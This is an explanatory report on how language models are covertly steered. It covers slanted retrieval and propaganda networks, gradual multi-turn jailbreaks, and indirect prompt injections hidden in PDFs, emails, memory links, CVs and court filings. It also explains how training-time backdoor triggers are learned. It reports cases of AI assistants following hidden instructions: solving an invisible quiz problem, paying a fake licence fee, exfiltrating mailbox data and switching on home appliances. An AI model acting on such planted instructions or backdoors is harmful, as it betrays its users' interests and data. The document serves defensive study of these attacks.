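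An employee can also add an instruction without the company's approval. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI later said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor the answers around the clock.

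This account comes from xAI, which did not name the person responsible. Users noticed the change within hours because the replies were plainly off topic. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to notice, because the answers would have been on topic.

An operator who publishes a system prompt can still influence the model while it generates text, as Kuppa, Nicholls and Le-Khac describe in *Manipulating Prompts and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM Service Providers* (2024). They convert chosen words into the numerical form that the model uses internally and add the result to the output of one of its layers. In their experiment, they tried to make the text of GPT-J-6B, an older open model, sound more authoritative. This method leaves the prompt and the model's stored parameters unchanged, so an inspector who examined only those would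 not detect it.

### Documents written for retrieval

An outsider without access to the system prompt can write documents for the model to retrieve. A document affects the answer only if it appears in the search results and the model uses it.

Kuppa and colleagues tested whether rewriting a document makes a model more likely to cite it. They added a document to the search results for each of 70 questions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write five answers with citations. Then they had a model rewrite the document in more technical language and add statistics, which it was allowed to invent, and repeated the test. The document's citation score rose in six of seven groups of questions, in one case from 0 to 33, and hardly changed in the seventh. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper defines the score as a percentage change but lists separate scores before and after the rewrite.

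Unaltered news articles can also influence answers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked models about territorial disputes and gave them articles from different countries' state media. The answers moved toward the claims of the country whose articles the model was given, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers.

This result shows that an attacker whose article gets into the search results has a good chance of influencing the answer without hiding anything in the article. It does not show an attack, since governments also publish state media to influence human readers. Nor can developers simply remove this influence, because a retrieval system would be useless if documents never changed its answers.

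### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, may be an attempt to influence language models on a large scale. It publishes no original articles, only material from Russian state media, influencers and other sources, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports more than 190 websites in the network and more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

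The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network might be writing for the programs that collect text for language models, and called this "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the project's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda, so the network's purpose is still an inference.

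*LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the term. In the narrow sense, an attacker contaminates a model's training text. The broad sense also includes contaminating text that a finished model retrieves. Training text changes the model's parameters and can affect answers that cite no source, whereas a retrieved article has to compete with other results each time the model searches.

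NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made the network widely known in March 2025 when it published *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The report describes tests of ten leading chatbots with 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of cases, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no response in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

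*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, soon reported a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, with four separate runs of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of these used the links to support a false claim.

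The 34 came almost entirely from prompts about obscure details, such as specific allegations about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics on which reputable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds the Pravda article because hardly anything else exists. The researchers argue that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to many kinds of prompts.

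They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation. These objections may explain much of the gap. Obscure topics alone can't explain it, because ten of the audit's 13 prompts were also about narrow claims, including five taken from NewsGuard.

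The data-void argument works better against grooming in the narrow sense. If training on millions of Pravda articles had changed the models' general account of the war, common questions should have revealed it. But a data void only explains why planted articles reach an answer. It doesn't show whether someone planted them for that purpose. An attacker would do best to publish on topics that nobody else covers, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Other false stories reach chatbots without such a plan. Lawfare attributes some cases to narratives that had spread so widely that they appeared in search results.

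Two studies from 2026 found higher rates than the audit. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that Demos, a British think tank, tested models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation under EU and US sanctions. In 16.6% of the answers, the models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling users about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the total as 3,000 answers from five models.

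The Demos results may not apply to the products that most people use. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the tested model, which had been available only to developers. Mistral pointed out that the study used its raw models, not its finished assistant.

The highest rates so far come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) in October 2026. GDI deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media do not. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers included a warning or named the source. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all answers and Mistral in 34%.

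| Source | Models and answers | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | About 33% repeated the story |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 13 prompts, ten of them about narrow claims | 5% supported the claim |
| Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 5 models, 3,000 answers | 50 claims from a sanctioned organisation | 16.6% endorsed the claim or gave it legitimacy |
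| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models, 128 answers each | Topics with no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, about 20% and 34% as true |

These figures do not show that chatbots became worse between 2025 and 2026, since the studies used different models, questions and definitions of repetition. GDI's results support the data-void explanation, because the rates were high where other sources were missing. They also weaken the 2025 audit's reassuring conclusion, because current models still present such claims as true fairly often. Nobody in this dispute has shown how often ordinary users ask about such topics.

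Random variation adds to the uncertainty. GDI's researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It gave a different answer each time, ranging from a flat "yes" to a statement that there was no evidence. A test that asks each question only once can therefore be misleading about how a model behaves.

Citation counts also vary. An Institute for Strategic Dialogue study found that nearly one in five answers about the war referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources in responses*. The German broadcaster NDR found the Pravda network cited in answers to only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. State-controlled outlets are a much broader category than the Pravda network,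 and an answer may cite a source to reject it.

Separate evidence shows that propaganda can influence a model through training. Li and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Waight and others, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets and showed that further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. The experiment shows that such influence is possible, but not that the Pravda network has achieved it.

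The supply of training text is also changing for reasons unrelated to attacks. Li and colleagues examined a large collection of English web pages used for training. Among the pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last part of this rise came mainly from many independent outlets blocking web crawlers. State media made up only 0.19% of the English collection in 2025, but 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur. An attacker who publishes in a language with little online text therefore has far less competition.

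### Blocking known sources

Filtering training data with a list of propaganda websites is a form of signature matching, applied to sources. TildeOpen's developers used such a list to remove sanctioned domains, including the Pravda network, from their training data. This can work well against copied articles on known sites, but it misses the same claims on sites that aren't listed.

GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the blocklist, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the contested claim was similar in the two conditions, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but Claude clearly still agreed with the claim in some answers after the listed sites were removed.

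*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of search results, helps explain this. It covers 2,183 documents in nine languages that search engines returned for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained readers judged that 388 of the documents supported the narrative. A combined list of known propaganda sites found only 35% of these 388, and only 43% of the documents it flagged supported the narrative.

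Of the 251 supporting documents that the list missed, 69% were on the websites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz*, which argued that sanctions against Russia were hurting Europe rather than Russia. A list that included *taz* would block a lot of ordinary journalism. The commentary may also have been sincere, and a document can support a narrative without being part of a campaign.

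The readers often found the judgement difficult. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They disagreed most about narratives that depend on interpretation, such as whether the Russian economy can prosper under sanctions.

### Gradual steering in conversation

An attacker can also spread the steering across many messages. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a balanced article about a vaccine, then in later messages asks for a shorter version, a warmer tone, a parent's point of view and fewer statistics. These are all common editing requests, but if each revision removes some of the qualifications, the result may be a leaflet that frightens parents with true but very rare cases.

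The model's own replies also steer its later answers, because the software puts the whole exchange back into the context window after each turn. A reply that has accepted a one-sided premise therefore makes a similar continuation more likely. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) documents a related jailbreak, which led several commercial chatbots from general questions to content they would normally have refused to write.

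A filter that scores messages one at a time blocks any message that scores above a threshold. In the vaccine example, every message would score low, because a request like "make it shorter" looks harmless on its own. Lowering the threshold enough to catch these messages would also block the same requests from everyone else. A check on the chatbot's answers might catch a final text that is openly harmful, but not one that misleads by omission.

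A calculation with invented numbers shows what the filter loses by treating messages separately. Suppose there is one manipulator for every 1,000 ordinary users, and a manipulator is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each message in a conversation. One message raises the odds that the sender is a manipulator from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, which would not justify blocking anybody. If the messages were independent evidence, 20 of them would raise the odds to about 3,325 to 1,000, a probability of 77%. Messages in a real conversation depend on one another, so the gain would be smaller, but a filter has to examine the whole conversation to get any of it.

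### Effects on readers

A biased answer does harm only if it influences someone. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a later survey also leaned that way. Their opinions may have shifted partly because people can come to believe an argument when they put it into their own text.

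In later experiments, described in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Participants tended to adopt opinions that matched the chatbot's bias, even when that bias was opposed to their own party.

In the shopping study by Lin and colleagues, the share of participants who would pick the target brand rose from 25% to 57% for televisions and from 11% to 41% for parcel delivery. The rise was statistically significant for four of the six products, but not for laptops or internet providers. Participants were less likely to notice a brand that appeared later in the answer, which suggests an attacker gains most from influencing the first few words.

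These results probably overstate the effect of a typical attack. Lin and colleagues selected prompts with especially large effects, and their participants were not spending their own money. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which state media changed foreign readers' views of a government, so propaganda can persuade without a chatbot. Biased answers can change opinions and choices in an experiment, but none of this work followed the readers of a real campaign against language models, so we don't know how much the Pravda network, for instance, has changed anyone's mind.

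### The four conditions

All four kinds of steering use material that is common in harmless text, so a signature that matched the word "superior", an instruction to recommend the company's products, or criticism of sanctions would constantly raise false alarms. The table shows that the four kinds differ more on the other three conditions.

| Route | Shared pattern | Rare in harmless material | Same view as the target | Present at inspection |
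|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in a prompt | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operator's instructions | No | No | Only for tools with access to the system prompt | Yes, in the system prompt |
| Retrieved articles | Only for copied text and known sites | No | Yes, if the tool checks retrieved pages | Yes |
| Articles in training data | Only for copied text and known sites | No | Only for tools that check the training data | Before training, but not when a user asks a question |
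| Gradual conversation | No | No | No, if the tool checks messages separately | Not in any single message |

Kumar and Lakkaraju's character sequences are an exception. They are rare in harmless text, so a tool that looks for gibberish might find them, although each sequence can be different. When an attack uses synonyms, a tool has nothing to match even if it inspects the exact text that the model receives. Better access would help more with the operator's instructions, because a company could compare the prompt in use with the version it approved. That check would have found the change to Grok's prompt, whatever its wording, unless the person who made the change could also alter the approved copy.

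## Hidden instructions in documents, web pages and memory

Synonyms and slanted articles influence what an assistant writes, but to make it do something specific, such as send a file or save a note, an attacker usually has to include an instruction, and has good reason to hide it from the user. This hidden instruction is a latent exploit, most often an indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that such an attack may work without user input, and that engineers can't solve the problem permanently.

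### One injection, stage by stage

Suppose a furniture company wants a customer's AI assistant to favour its products. The company adds a sentence in white type at the bottom of its PDF catalogue, asking any AI model to record it as the customer's preferred supplier.

The company can plant the sentence without access to the customer's systems. It emails the catalogue, and an employee files it in a shared folder.

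The white sentence has no effect until someone asks the assistant about desks and the retrieval system fetches the part of the catalogue that contains it. Many such systems split documents into passages and store a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each one. They convert the question in the same way and fetch the passages with the most similar numbers. A passage that contains only the white sentence might never match a question about desks, so the sentence is more likely to be fetched if it sits among the product descriptions. On the open web, a search engine selects the pages, and attackers can fill a page with keywords to improve its ranking.

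The software then extracts the passage's text and copies it into the context window. This usually discards the text's colour and size, so the model receives the white sentence in the same form as the price of a desk. Because nothing enforces a boundary between data and instructions, the model may recommend the company in its answer, or produce a request to save the note, which the surrounding software carries out. It may also ignore the sentence.

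A saved note stays in the assistant's memory even if someone deletes the catalogue. If the assistant has no memory, the attack can still recur whenever it retrieves the catalogue.

The attack fails if any stage fails. If users ask *N* relevant questions, the expected number of successes is

*N* × P(the system retrieves the passage) × P(the sentence survives extraction) × P(the model acts on it)

where each probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 4%, the attack works once in 500 questions. That is of little use against a single customer. But if a public page is relevant to 100,000 questions, it would succeed about 200 times, and the attacker has to plant it only once.

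### What a person sees and what the model receives

A PDF contains instructions for drawing characters in a certain place, font, size and colour, which a viewer follows to display the page. A text extractor collects the characters and often ignores their appearance, so it also returns characters that are white, tiny, covered by a picture or outside the edge of the page.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page's code comments, which browsers don't display, in the metadata that describes the page to search engines, or in headers, the lines of technical information that the server sends before the page. They can also use style rules to make text transparent or move it off the screen.

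*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the web survey based on known phrases, found injections in all these places. It confirmed 15,387 injections, about 70% of them in parts of a page or server response that browsers never display. Slightly more than half were in headers. When the researchers opened the pages that had injections in ordinary page elements, only about 5% of these injections were visible, and about a third had disappeared since the original scan.

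Hidden text affects a model only if the software passes it on. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, supplying each page in four forms, for 5,200 trials in total. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with the page's code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the complete server response. Small models did worst, following it in 8% of plain-text trials. The researchers attribute the difference to the conversion to plain text, which removes evidence in the code that someone hid the sentence, such as a comment marker or a style rule.

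The rates for code and server responses are low partly because these inputs were often too long for the models, which caused errors in 20% and 26% of trials respectively. Conversion to plain text may also have removed some injections, in which case the compliance rate for those that remained would be higher than 3.9%. In six trials, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

Images can also carry instructions that people don't see. A model that accepts images may recognise lettering too faint for a person to notice, and an image on a web page can have a text description that browsers normally don't show. The web survey covered only text, so it doesn't estimate how common injections in images are.

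Hidden text alone doesn't prove an attack. Web developers add hidden text for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. Scanned documents often have an invisible layer of recognised text that makes them searchable. A tool that rejected every file with hidden text would reject many legitimate pages and documents.

### A quiz with an invisible sixth problem

Hidden text doesn't have to tell a model to ignore its instructions. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two PDF versions of an algebra quiz. Both looked the same on the page, with five questions and an optional challenge, but the second also contained text that only software could extract. This text included a sixth problem, which asked for the solution of *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0 with all steps.

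Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both answered only the problems on the page for the ordinary quiz, but for the altered quiz they also solved the sixth problem, correctly giving 3 and 8 as the solutions.

The invisible text also asked the assistants to identify their provider and version, deal with a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*, but neither visibly did so. Claude noted that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not as instructions, but it solved the problem too.

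The sixth problem has the same form as the five legitimate ones. It doesn't mention AI, earlier instructions or secrecy, so a phrase filter could not block it without also blocking the rest of the quiz. The assistants accepted this request, which resembled their assigned work, after declining the ones that looked out of place.

The demonstration ran each assistant only once on each version, and Howard says it can't provide a failure rate. It is also debatable whether the assistants made a mistake, because the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and both assistants disclosed that the extra problem was not on the visible page. An invisible extra line in a list of invoices to pay would be more serious, but the demonstration did not test whether an assistant would pay it.

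### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's emails and documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract confidential data with a single email. In the Aim Labs account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to click on anything.

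The email contained instructions for Copilot. When Copilot retrieved the email during other work, the instructions led it to look up internal data and put that data into a web address on the attacker's server. A request to that address then delivered the data to the attacker. Ravia calls this technique "LLM scope violation". As with a confused deputy, the sender used Copilot's access to get data they had no right to.

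Microsoft already had defences against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the email got past a classifier Microsoft had trained to detect injections, and that the attack got around a measure that removes links from answers. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public learned of it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft repaired the service itself and knew of no attack on a customer. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

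EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product was open to such an attack, but not that criminals used it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to send data from a user's Gmail account to an attacker. The request came from the research agent's servers, so monitoring tools on the user's computer or company network might have recorded nothing, which could make such a theft hard for victims to notice. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The researchers had no evidence of real victims in this case either.

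### Planted memories

A memory planted in an AI assistant can take effect weeks after the attack. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant such memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button links to an AI assistant, and the link's address contains a prompt that appears in the assistant's input field when the user clicks. In the cases Microsoft found, the prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

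The user sees a summary and may never learn about the other request. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog. Weeks later, the director asks the assistant to compare cloud providers, and it strongly recommends the one it has been told to prefer.

A tool that inspected only the later conversation would find a normal question and a note about a trusted source, and the note could equally be the user's own preference. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of when the assistant saved the note and what prompted it. The prompt that led to the note also arrives as user input, so a filter that checks only retrieved documents would miss it.

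Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses, in industries including health, finance and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. Some prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate such buttons, whose makers advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

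These were attempts, and Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the notes. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Many assistants let users view and delete their memories, although few people are likely to check them after asking for a summary.

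An instruction can also stay inactive until later in the same conversation. Search Engine Journal describes an experiment from August 2025 in which Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations. The instructions entered the conversation when the user asked Gemini, Google's assistant, for a summary of the day, but took effect only when the user typed a common word such as "thanks". Gemini then opened the windows and turned on the boiler in a real apartment. The researchers had told Google that February, and before they published, Google added several defences, including a confirmation step for sensitive actions.

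### Scans of the open web

Three scans published in 2026 give some idea of how common hidden instructions are on the web. All three started from known phrases.

Google searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, for typical injection phrases. It used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each match, and people then reviewed the results. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's report, published in April, gives no absolute numbers, so this could mean a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

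Many of the instructions were pranks, advertising, attempts to improve AI summaries or measures to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were meant to make agents delete the user's files. Google thought the people who wrote them were mostly experimenting or joking, and saw little use of the advanced methods researchers had published.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reached a more alarming conclusion, that attackers are actively using injection as a weapon. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that the company found by searching for four phrases. One page tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another tells it to delete what may be a backup folder. Sewani doesn't document an agent that followed any of the instructions.

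Some of the ten are also hard to take seriously as attacks. One instruction is to write a poem about corn, and another is to insert the word "cows" repeatedly into summaries. A third is in a comment labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as camouflage, though the label could just as well be accurate. He also takes similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but people may have copied a popular joke. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

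*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports 15,387 cases. The researchers confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, or about 8 in a million. They found the rest through two services that search for computers connected to the internet. Among the pages for which an older copy existed, about two thirds had already contained an injection a year earlier.

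The authors of these instructions had very different aims, and some instructions served more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of the injections came from website operators. A site owner who tries to spoil the output of a program that copies the site without permission has a different motive from a thief, even if both use the same technique. The figures therefore measure how often people write hidden instructions to models, and only some of those instructions are attacks on users.

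The wording was very repetitive. 95% of the cases came from 54 templates, and 99% of the injections were instructions for the model to abandon its task. This repetition makes known attacks easier to catch with signatures, but it is partly a result of the method, because the search list consisted largely of phrases like "ignore previous instructions". The search would have missed a page with a hidden request as ordinary as Howard's sixth problem.

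The researchers describe their count as a lower bound that may leave out implicit, disguised and non-English instructions. Google also says its search might miss uncommon signatures. Such scans find crude attacks but can't count subtle ones, so they don't show that most attackers are unsophisticated. For the same reason, the 32% increase could reflect more people copying well-known phrases.

### A fraudulent licence fee

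Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* tested how models respond to real fraudulent sites. One site posed as the documentation for a library, a package of reusable code. Its creators claimed that programmers had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and repeated this in metadata and in text outside the visible page. They also filled the page with keywords so that an agent looking for help would be more likely to find it.

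Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. No real money was at stake, and the agent had no spending limit. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The test did not include a version of the page without the hidden text. The visible page also offered the key for sale, so some of the four models might have paid anyway, as a person might have. A request to buy a licence is also normal in software documentation, so the instruction fitted the agent's task, like the sixth problem in the quiz.

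There is no sign that any agent paid the site through its cryptocurrency wallet. SC Media reported that the wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the page requested. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the fraudsters may have kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the official source. Zscaler asked the 26 models which sites they trusted. None chose the fake when the material included the real DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the material included other websites but not the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Models were more likely to accept the fake when a reliable source was missing, as with the data voids that Russian propaganda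 exploits.

### Hidden text in CVs

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided much of the problem with phrase searches by looking for concealment. They examined 196,682 CVs that the recruitment software company hireEZ had collected over several years. Hiring is an attractive setting for injection because, as *ResumeShield* (2026) points out, applicants write the documents that the model uses to evaluate them.

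Zhang and colleagues used two detectors. One checks whether each piece of text is extremely small, blends into the background or leaves almost no mark on the page. A language model then classifies the suspicious pieces as manipulation attempts or formatting accidents. The other converts the CV into images and gives them to a model together with the extracted text. The model checks for words that appear in the text but not the images and assesses whether someone hid them deliberately.

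About 1% of the CVs contained hidden injections. More than 90% of these injections had no explicit instructions, only information that might help the applicant, such as lists of skills or invented experience. A search for explicit instructions would have missed them and found injections in less than 0.1% of the CVs.

The researchers count this hidden information as "data injection", but some of it may not have been meant for a language model. Hidden keywords can also fool older recruitment software that counts matching words, and part of the collection goes back six and a half years. The share of affected CVs rose sharply at times in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of affected CVs kept growing because people submitted more CVs.

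One of the researchers works for hireEZ, which uses both detectors in its products, so the company has an interest in the problem appearing serious. The 1% figure also does not measure how many applicants benefited. *ResumeShield* proposes a more useful measure for experiments, which counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome.

### Preprints and a court filing

Some scientists have tried the same trick on reviewers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found preprints containing hidden prompts that instructed AI models to give positive reviews. Preprints are papers that researchers post online before or during peer review, and these came from authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. Search Engine Journal reports that some authors defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who secretly used AI. Zhicheng Lin, who analysed 18 of the papers, rejected this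 defence because someone setting a trap would have told the model not to review the paper, whereas these authors asked for praise.

Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin tested such prompts in a study published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, they inserted hidden instructions at three positions in 100 real papers and had ChatGPT and Gemini review the papers repeatedly, producing 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review, refuse the task or direct the reviewer to a website worked more than 98% of the time on both systems. Instructions to insert an invisible watermark worked 94% of the time on ChatGPT and 88% on Gemini.

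These rates are far higher than those in the other tests:

| Source | Hidden text | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 100 instructions from real websites | Summarise the page, given as plain text | Models complied in 3.9% of trials |
| Zscaler | A false licence requirement | Help with a programming problem | 4 of 26 models paid |
| Zscaler | A claim that a fake site is official | Identify trusted sites | None to 1 of 26 models accepted the site, depending on the other sources |
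| Torrielli and colleagues, according to Search Engine Journal | Instructions written for AI reviewers | Review a scientific paper | More than 98% success for three kinds of instruction |

The most likely explanation is how well the instructions fit the task. Torrielli and colleagues wrote their text for a model that was reviewing a paper, while the instructions from the web had various purposes and mostly tried to replace the task. The studies also used different models and definitions of success, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to fit. Still, the low rate on the web should not reassure anyone who uses a model for one predictable task, such as reviewing papers or screening applicants.

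Court filings are another predictable place for hidden instructions. On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with hidden text in three-point white type. The text was an instruction for any AI model that processed the document to produce text that agreed with the filing. A person discovered it because the pages had more white space than the man's earlier filings. He later called the text an audit of whether the court used AI.

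Judge Walter Spader Jr. sanctioned him on 6 August. According to Search Engine Journal, the judge wrote that the attempt was improper even though it had failed to reach its target. The case is good evidence that someone tried to influence a court through a model, but it doesn't show whether such an attempt would work.

### The four conditions

Hidden instructions meet more of the conditions for signature detection than openly slanted text does, but whether a tool detects them depends on their wording and on where it scans.

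| Case | Shared pattern | Rare in harmless material | Same view as the target | Present at inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases on web pages | Yes, for known templates | Not in writing about security | Only if the tool also checks comments, headers and hidden elements | Yes |
| Hidden quiz problem or CV keywords | No | No | Only if the tool extracts the same text as the assistant | Yes |
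| EchoLeak's email | No fixed wording | Uncertain | Only if the tool checks what Copilot retrieves | The instruction is, but the stolen data appear only in the later request |
| "Summarize with AI" links | Often, in words such as "remember" | Probably, in links to AI assistants | Only if the tool decodes the link | In the link, but not in the later conversation |

Signatures are most promising for detecting the links. Microsoft recommends that security teams search emails and chat messages for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". These words are common in ordinary writing, but a normal link to an assistant would rarely need them. Security teams have to search before the user clicks or soon afterwards, because the saved note may not record the link.

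In documents, whether text is hidden can be a better clue to an attack than how it is worded. Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text can reveal hidden text whether it is written as a command or as a quiz problem. This comparison can't find instructions in plain view, such as the deletion command that Forcepoint found in the visible part of a page. It also flags harmless hidden text, so Zhang and colleagues still needed a language model to judge the text's purpose.

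## Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor in its parameters. The model's later input then only has to contain the trigger, not a hidden instruction.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two kinds of behaviour. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* and a trigger *T*:

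P(*y* | *x*) = P_target(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and P_baseline(*y* | *x*) otherwise

Nobody programs this rule. The model learns it from examples. Suppose a company trains an assistant on questions and answers about office suppliers, and an attacker adds a few hundred questions that contain the odd phrase "blue harbour 19", each with an answer that recommends the attacker's firm. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

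loss = −Σ log P(answer | question)

over all the examples. A model that ignored the phrase would give the attacker's answers a low probability. A model that always recommended the firm would give the ordinary answers a low probability. The loss is lowest when the recommendation depends on the phrase, so training moves the parameters in that direction. The ordinary examples therefore help the attacker, because they teach the model to behave normally at all other times.

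Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and its false trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it. An effective backdoor has a success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0. Standard tests of a model's abilities don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model gets a normal score. Testers also can't realistically guess the trigger, because five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10²⁵ different sequences.

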